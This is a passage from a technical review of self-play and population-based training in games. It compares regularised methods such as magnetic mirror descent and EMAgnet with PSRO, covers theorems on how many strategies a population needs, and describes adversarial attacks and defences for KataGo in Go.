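Rudolph and colleagues report that magnetic mirror descent reaches an exploitability of about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. They measured this with a learned attacker, so the true values are probably somewhat higher. The reported values are far lower than PSRO's but more than a hundred times the exact solver's, and a best response would still win a good deal from these policies.

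Dark Hex is the exception in the table because the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins. With the same settings, PSRO found an equilibrium there on some seeds but not on others. In the other games, PSRO was probably held back by the limit of 10 million training steps. When Rudolph and colleagues let each new policy train for up to 20 times as many games, the 10th-percentile results got worse, at 0.88 to 0.97, presumably because fewer policies could be trained within that limit.

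### How far to trust the comparison

Rudolph and colleagues don't claim to have settled the question. Four of their five games are closely related and use a 3×3 board. They ran only the original versions of neural fictitious self-play and PSRO, although dozens of improved variants exist. The training was short, and preliminary tests suggested that every algorithm would keep improving past 10 million steps, so a method that learns slowly at first could catch up.

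The initial settings for tuning may also have favoured the policy-gradient methods. Their entropy bonus started from a value used by Sokota and colleagues, which earlier work had tested on two of the same five games. Many of the defaults for neural fictitious self-play came from an example for Leduc poker, which has 936 information states. Rudolph and colleagues varied most settings by up to a factor of eight in either direction, which may not be enough to find good settings for a game with millions of information states.

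Still, I think the most natural reading is right that a well-tuned entropy bonus makes self-play a serious competitor at a small budget, and that earlier papers dismissed PPO without giving it one. Populations may still be useful.

### When most moves are bad

A uniform magnet pulls the policy towards every move, including terrible ones. Suppose we add forfeit moves to rock-paper-scissors that lose 2 to any real move and tie with each other. At α = 0.5, the regularised equilibrium makes each real move about 55 times as likely as each forfeit, so the policy forfeits 0.6% of the time if there is one way to forfeit and 86% of the time if there are 1,000. Long games have many such bad options, since most sequences of moves accomplish nothing.

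Maidment and colleagues' method, EMAgnet, replaces the uniform magnet with a slow-moving copy of the policy. After each update, every weight in the copy moves a small fraction τ of the way towards the corresponding weight in the policy. Once the policy stops forfeiting, the copy gradually stops too, and the pull no longer favours forfeiting. The copy also retains some trace of the strategies the policy has recently cycled through. GARIP uses a similar running average.

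Maidment and colleagues tested this on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker, and four-card Goofspiel, a bidding game. Each game came in three versions. The "forfeit" version adds one losing move to every decision. In the "control" version, the player chooses a move by walking across a grid to its square. The time limit allows exactly as many steps as the walk requires, so a single wasted step means a forfeit. The table shows average exploitability over 24 seeds for each method, all of which are built on PPO.

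| Game | Uniform pull, linear schedule | Uniform pull, power-law schedule | EMAgnet, last policy | EMAgnet, slow copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| – with forfeit | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| – control | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| – with forfeit | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| – control | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
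| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| – with forfeit | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| – control | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

In plain biased rock-paper-scissors, the differences are within the noise. In the other eight games, at least one of EMAgnet's two policies was significantly better than both versions of the uniform pull. In the control version of biased rock-paper-scissors, a strong uniform pull kept the policy forfeiting. Once the pull was weak enough for the policy to stop forfeiting, it was too weak to make the policy mix its moves, and the policy settled near a single move.

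The slow copy often beat the policy it was copying, by a significant margin in four games. So the best policy here is still a kind of average, though a single network can hold it. Averaging weights isn't the same as averaging strategies, and it has not been proven to approximate fictitious play's mixture.

All nine games are far smaller than the five in Rudolph and colleagues' study. The obvious next experiment is to run EMAgnet on those five and compute its exact exploitability, but nobody has yet published it.

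### Go and StarCraft

Three of the five games have more information states than the 10 million training steps, so the networks must have generalised to situations they never saw. This is mildly encouraging for larger games, but Texas hold'em and Go are vastly larger, and the main difficulty there may be exploration rather than cycling. An entropy bonus keeps every move possible at each turn, but if a plan needs ten particular moves in a row and the policy gives each a 1% chance, the plan comes up on average once in 10^20 games.

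Stratego is the best evidence that regularised self-play scales. Both Stratego systems showed their strength mainly in matches, however, which say little about exploitability.

In StarCraft, AlphaStar was trained with a pull of this kind, a penalty for drifting from the imitation network. As far as I can tell, DeepMind kept the penalty on when it compared ways of choosing training opponents, and agents trained by naive self-play still typically lost to at least one of their own past versions. This is only weak evidence against relying on a pull alone, because the reference network never changed and DeepMind set the penalty's strength to preserve human skills, not to stop cycles.

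An unbeatable policy in Go can be deterministic, so there is less need for regularisation that makes the policy mix its moves. A more random policy might reach unusual positions more often, but neither study tested whether regularisation removes blind spots in games like Go.

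## How many strategies must training cover before a policy is hard to exploit?

Training against a population protects a policy only against the kinds of play in that population. No population can contain every strategy, since even Tic-Tac-Toe has about 10^567 pure strategies. Depending on the theorem, the number that is enough ranges from one to more than any computer could store. In experiments, two training opponents were enough in one game, but nine rounds of attack and defence were too few in Go.

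### Covering a whole layer

The largest requirements come from Czarnecki and colleagues' layered games, in which every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. Suppose training stores a fixed number of strategies, and each round adds one that beats all of them and drops an old one. Once training reaches the widest layer or a higher one, it is certain to reach the top if it can store as many strategies as there are in the strongest layer it has reached. Before that, the guarantee requires room for every strategy in the widest layer.

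A new strategy has to beat the strongest stored strategy, so it can't come from a lower layer. If it comes from the same layer, it can't be one already stored, because a strategy can't beat itself. Each round without progress therefore stores one more member of the layer. Once the whole layer is stored, the next strategy has to come from a higher layer. Higher layers are smaller, so the same store is big enough for them too.

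Whether a limited population of past strategies prevents cycling depends on which strategy training drops. Dropping the oldest works. If training always dropped the newest, it could keep cycling through rock, paper and scissors while much weaker strategies filled the other places. A population of two can also be enough to break the cycle, although the theorem requires three, because none of the three moves beats both rock and paper.

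Real games don't have clean layers, so Czarnecki and colleagues prove a similar result for Nash clusters. If the population includes every member of one cluster, any strategy that beats the whole population belongs to a stronger cluster. It can't come from the same cluster, because it would have to beat itself, or from a weaker one, because a cluster as a whole never loses to a weaker one.

The five-strategy table from earlier, with clusters {T}, {A, B, C} and {D}, shows why the whole cluster matters. If the population contains only C, D counts as an improvement because it beats C, although D is the weakest strategy in the table. If the population contains A, B and C, only T beats all of them.

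Nobody can know the size of a layer or a cluster in advance, because measuring a layer means working through the whole game. As Czarnecki and colleagues point out, anyone who could do that could solve the game. We do have a lower bound for Go. If Go were a layered game, its cycle of at least 2^1,000 strategies would lie in a single layer. A training run that succeeds at Go would then have to start above that layer or get past it without covering it.

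Czarnecki and colleagues also looked for the necessary population size by experiment, using the tables of roughly 1,000 sampled players per game that they had built to study the spinning top. They started with the few weakest players as the population. In each round, they replaced the oldest member with the weakest player that beat the population on average. This imitates a learner that improves as little as possible.

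Small populations got stuck in cycles. Larger ones became stronger before cycling, and almost all of the real games had a critical population size beyond which training reached the strongest players. In the Elo game, where ratings alone determine the results, a population of one was enough.

In the disc game, no population size was enough. A strategy's average payoff against several points on the disc equals its payoff against the point at their average position, and some strategy beats that point unless it is exactly the centre.

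The critical sizes come from tables with about 1,000 players, and each table is a tiny sample of its game. They show that a threshold can exist, but not where it would be for a network that can play any strategy it is able to learn.

### A small mixture is enough in principle

A different theorem gives much smaller numbers. In 1994, Lipton and Young proved in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* that a player can get close to the best possible guarantee by picking at random, with equal probability, from a small set of strategies. Ingo Althöfer proved the same result independently.

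Let payoffs run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and suppose the opponent has n pure strategies. The optimal mixture may use an enormous number of strategies. But for any ε, there is an even mixture of about

k = ln n / (2ε²)

strategies that guarantees a payoff within ε of the optimal one. The proof draws the strategies at random:

1. Draw k strategies from the optimal mixture, allowing repeats.
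2. Pick any one of the opponent's strategies. The optimal mixture earns at least the value of the game against it. The sample's payoff is an average of k independent draws, so Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value) puts the chance that it falls short by ε or more at no more than e^(−2kε²).
3. Add up this chance over all n opponent strategies. The expected number of them that hold the sample to a shortfall of ε or more is at most n × e^(−2kε²).
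4. If k is larger than ln n / (2ε²), this expected number is below 1. The actual number is always whole, so for at least one possible sample it must be 0.

For Tic-Tac-Toe, ln n is about 1,306. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 1,306 / 0.02, or about 65,000 strategies. If a draw counts as half a win, this mixture would score at least 40% against any opponent, which is an exploitability of at most 0.2 on the −1 to 1 scale used for most of the exploitability figures above. Reducing ε to 0.01 takes 6.5 million strategies.

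The bound grows slowly with the number of opponents, n, since squaring n only doubles k. But n grows exponentially with the number of positions in a game, so ln n is roughly proportional to the number of positions. Go has around 10^170 positions, and the formula gives about 3 × 10^172 strategies at ε = 0.1.

The mixture needs fewer strategies if we count only opponents that someone could build. About 2^b opponents can be written down in b bits, so at ε = 0.1 the mixture needs about 35 strategies per bit. For opponents with a million parameters of 16 bits each, that is about 550 million strategies, still far more than any league has stored.

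These are worst-case figures for games of a given size, and a particular game may need far fewer strategies. In Tic-Tac-Toe, a single perfect player never loses, so a population of one is enough.

Lipton and Young have a second version for a player who learns what the opponent is doing and then chooses the best of several strategies. For each opponent, only one strategy in the set has to do well. The chance that all k sampled strategies do badly falls quickly as k grows, so the set can be smaller. In Tic-Tac-Toe, about 7,200 strategies are enough for at least one of them to score 40% against any given opponent. This version is closer to a StarCraft policy that scouts its opponent and then responds.

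One reason the theorem doesn't solve the training problem is that it guarantees safety only for the mixture. A single policy trained against that mixture can still be highly exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, "always play rock" is a best response to the uniform mixture, even though it always loses to paper.

The other reason is that the proof samples strategies from the optimal mixture, which training is meant to find. Lipton and Young mention a later greedy method that finds these small mixtures, but it needs the full payoff table.

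### Finding it can take exponentially long

Double oracle is the natural method for building such a mixture, because it repeatedly adds a best response to the equilibrium of the strategies found so far. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) shows that the algorithm can need an enormous population even when one strategy would be enough.

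In the main example, two players each pick a number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. Equal numbers tie. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick the highest number, and that single strategy is unexploitable.

Suppose the highest number in either population so far is M. Picking M + 1 beats every number found so far and earns the bonus against M. Any higher number also beats them all but never earns the bonus, so a best response never goes above M + 1. Double oracle therefore raises M by at most one per round.

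Double oracle can need many rounds even in a short game. If each player spells out a number in binary, one bit at a time and without seeing the other's bits, 20 moves each are enough for about a million numbers. Starting from random numbers, double oracle would need at least 350,000 rounds on average. Each extra move doubles that minimum, while the number of states in the game grows only in proportion to the number of moves.

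Breaking ties differently can't help, because the best response and the equilibrium are unique in every round of this game. Learning is slow because the best response is greedy. A learner that jumped straight to the top number would be finished, but it would earn 1 point instead of 2. The extra move B in the four-move game was a milder case of this, since naive self-play never tried it.

Zhang and Sandholm's results are weaker for games in which players see everything, because they assume that double oracle breaks ties in the worst possible way. When the game is also a tree, with only one route to each position, the results assume the worst possible starting strategies too. Zhang and Sandholm note that double oracle usually converges very quickly in practice, reaching strong play after tens or hundreds of rounds in games too large to list. So their theorem rules out a general guarantee of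 fast convergence, but it isn't evidence that a typical run will be this slow.

Another of their games shows how much the number of strategies required depends on the exploitability we accept. One player secretly picks a string of 20 bits and the other tries to guess it. The hider's only perfect strategy is to choose evenly among the roughly one million possible strings, so an exact equilibrium needs all of them. But a hider who chooses evenly among only 100 strings loses just 1% of games, and double oracle reaches that level in about 200 rounds.

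Other versions of double oracle add individual moves at each decision instead of complete strategies. According to Zhang and Sandholm, these versions need at most a polynomial number of rounds in the size of the game. Some rounds may still take a lot of computation.

*Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies extensive-form double oracle, the best known of these methods. The method halves its target error each time it enlarges the restricted game. Because the work needed grows with one over the square of the error, each enlargement can make the next stage take up to four times as much work, and after ten enlargements the factor can reach about a million. The paper's variant changes how often it computes best responses and has a polynomial bound on the total number of samples.

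### More opponents in two small games

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested whether training against more opponents makes a policy harder to attack. They trained one main policy against n opponents at once. The opponents had the same network design and objective, and differed only in their random starting weights. Training alternated between improving the opponents and improving the main policy against all of them. Czempin and Gleave then froze the main policy and trained new attackers against it.

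The first game was Laser Tag, in which two players on a grid with obstacles score by hitting each other with a light beam. Self-play policies trained for 25 million steps, and the average attacker overtook them after fewer than 15 million.

Training against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents increasingly slowed the attack, though each increase helped less than the one before. The attacker needed almost twice as many training steps against the policy trained with 80 opponents as against the self-play victim.

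The defence took a lot of computation because every opponent trained for as long as the main policy. With 80 opponents, training took 81 × 25 million steps, or about 2 billion, while no attacker trained for more than 50 million. Czempin and Gleave think this is often acceptable, since a defender may have far more computing power than an attacker or may be able to limit how many games an attacker can play.

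Two opponents were enough in the second game, Simple Push. The defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the aggressor has to work it out by watching. Czempin and Gleave trained aggressors against 2, 4, 8 or 16 opponents, and all were about equally hard to attack. To do better than a victim's ordinary opponents, attackers needed at least as much training as the victim had received.

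Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends more on how many broad strategies a game has than on how many positions. Simple Push has only a handful of strategies, while Laser Tag allows more variation. This is plausible, but Simple Push may be a special case. No attack worked in its original version, so they added a channel that let the players send each other meaningless messages. Attacks then worked with 50 or more possible messages and failed with fewer than 25. A policy can defend itself by learning to ignore the messages, which may take only a little variety among its opponents.

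The Laser Tag results are also noisy. Each population size had five victims, with three attackers per victim, and some policies trained by self-play without a population were hard to attack. Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained policies on average. Against self-play policies, the attackers' average results got worse after about 20 million steps, so self-play looked more robust by the end of the longest attacks. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training against self-play victims was unstable, which would mean that this late advantage came more from the attackers' problems than from the victims' strength. They also used only one attack method.

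### Attack and defence in Go

Go allows far more unusual strategies, and even a defender that had trained against many attacks lost to new ones. The attack by Wang and colleagues mainly targeted KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. It works by capturing a ring of KataGo's stones that surrounds a small enemy group.

KataGo's developer then added the attack to the program's training. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more such positions. The updated program defended well against the original attacker.

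Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new attackers against the updated versions. They also tried a more thorough defence, with nine rounds of attack and defence:

1. Train the defender until its results stop improving, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself.
2. Freeze the defender, and train the attacker until it wins most games or uses up its computing budget.
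3. Go back to step 1 with the new attacker.

The table shows how some of the new attackers performed. "Visits" measures how much the defender searches before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Defender | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded with attack positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Seeded with attack positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
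| Seeded with attack positions, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | The same fresh attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The attacker sets this up so that it brings one of its dead groups back to life. Training this attacker took only 6% as much computing power as training the victim.

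Over nine rounds of training, neither the defenders nor the attackers showed signs of cycling or forgetting. With at least 16 visits, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. At 256 visits, each defender quickly reached a win rate above 95% against the latest attacker, though rarely 100%. The attackers could also beat all the earlier defenders. A test against old opponents would therefore have found steady progress.

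But the fresh attacker in the table started from an early, unfinished version of the original attacker and never trained against the eight intermediate defenders. It still learned to win most games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the computing power used for the final defender. It was much less effective when the defender searched more, and another new attacker, which Tseng and colleagues trained from the finished original, also failed at high visits. The defence therefore made attacks harder, especially for an attacker starting afresh. The last attacker of the series, which had trained against each defender in turn, won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits with 26% of the final defender's computing power.

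The attackers in the nine-round series all won by capturing a ring, but they varied its position, its size and the pattern of stones inside it. A person who understands one version can defend against the others about as easily, whereas the network apparently learned each version more or less separately. A human would therefore count all nine rounds as the same strategy. How many versions training must cover depends on how many examples the network needs before it generalises to the rest, and in this case that number is still unknown.

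Some defenders also looked safer than they were. The attackers trained against the defenders from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did relatively badly, but the final attacker beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers did badly because they had got stuck, not because the defence was starting to work.

The bottleneck was finding attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as defending across the nine rounds. Because defending against a known attack takes relatively little computing power, Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and that faster ways of generating them would help. They also suggest population methods such as PSRO, which nobody seems to have tried at this scale in Go. KataGo's developer added positions from two of the newer attacks to the program's training in February 2024, but the May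 2024 version in the table still lost to the next attack. No stronger defence for KataGo seems to have appeared since.

### What should we count?

The experiments measure coverage in different ways, and some of these measures are poor indicators of exploitability. Population size is the easiest to report and one of the least informative. Increasing the number of opponents from 2 to 16 made no difference in Simple Push, and Han and colleagues' StarCraft league kept growing while almost every player in it built the same five types of unit.

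Researchers have therefore tried to measure how different the policies are. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, distinguish two kinds of measure:

- Behavioural diversity compares what policies do, meaning how often each situation and move comes up when they play.
- Response diversity, also known as payoff diversity, compares their results against a set of opponents. A new policy adds to it if no mixture of the existing policies would get the same results.

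Measuring diversity only by how policies behave, or only by the results they get, misses some differences between them. Two policies can behave almost identically and get very different results, as when one wrong turn in a maze decides whether a policy succeeds. Two policies can also get the same results against every known opponent but play quite differently against a new one. Liu and colleagues reward new policies for both kinds of diversity, and report lower exploitability in small games than with earlier methods.

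A more basic problem is that increasing payoff diversity is neither necessary nor sufficient for making a population less exploitable, as Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*. The four-move game, where B beats each of rock, paper and scissors by 0.5, illustrates both points.

Suppose a population contains rock, paper and scissors, and we measure its diversity by the range of payoffs its mixtures can earn against an opponent that always plays rock. That range is already −1 to 1, so adding a fourth strategy, B, which earns 0.5 against rock, adds no diversity. Yet it reduces the exploitability of the population's best mixture from 0.5 to 0. By the same measure, B alone is much less diverse than rock, paper and scissors together, because it can earn only 0.5 against rock. But B beats every mixture of the other three, and no strategy beats B.

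Rewarding payoff diversity can encourage a policy to lose on purpose, because losing in a new way counts as a new result. Yao and colleagues suspect that this is why Liu and colleagues introduced their payoff term only later in training.

Their alternative is to measure a population by the exploitability of the best mixture in its policy hull, the set of all mixtures the population can produce. If one population's hull contains another's, its best mixture is no more exploitable than the other's. The best mixture's exploitability is 0 when the hull contains an equilibrium, and under PSRO with exact best responses it never rises from one round to the next. However, the equilibrium that PSRO computes from its payoff table can become more exploitable for a while.

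Yao and colleagues turn this into a training method by rewarding each new policy for its distance from the current hull. They report that the resulting policies are significantly less exploitable than those from other PSRO variants.

A larger hull doesn't necessarily lower exploitability, though. If a population already contains rock, paper and scissors, adding a strategy that resigns immediately enlarges the hull but doesn't change exploitability. The guarantee also applies only when one hull contains the other, so it can't rank two populations whose hulls each include strategies the other lacks. And it concerns the best mixture in the hull, which is hard to identify without knowing every possible opponent.

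The most direct measure is how much compute a successful attack takes, because it shows how hard the policy is to beat rather than how varied its training was. Tseng and colleagues use it, as do Czempin and Gleave, and it is the only one of these measures that anyone has applied to a superhuman Go program. However, the result depends heavily on the attacker. The nine-round defender was nearly safe from the fresh attacker at 4,096 visits, but it was in serious trouble against the last attacker of the series even at 65,536 visits.
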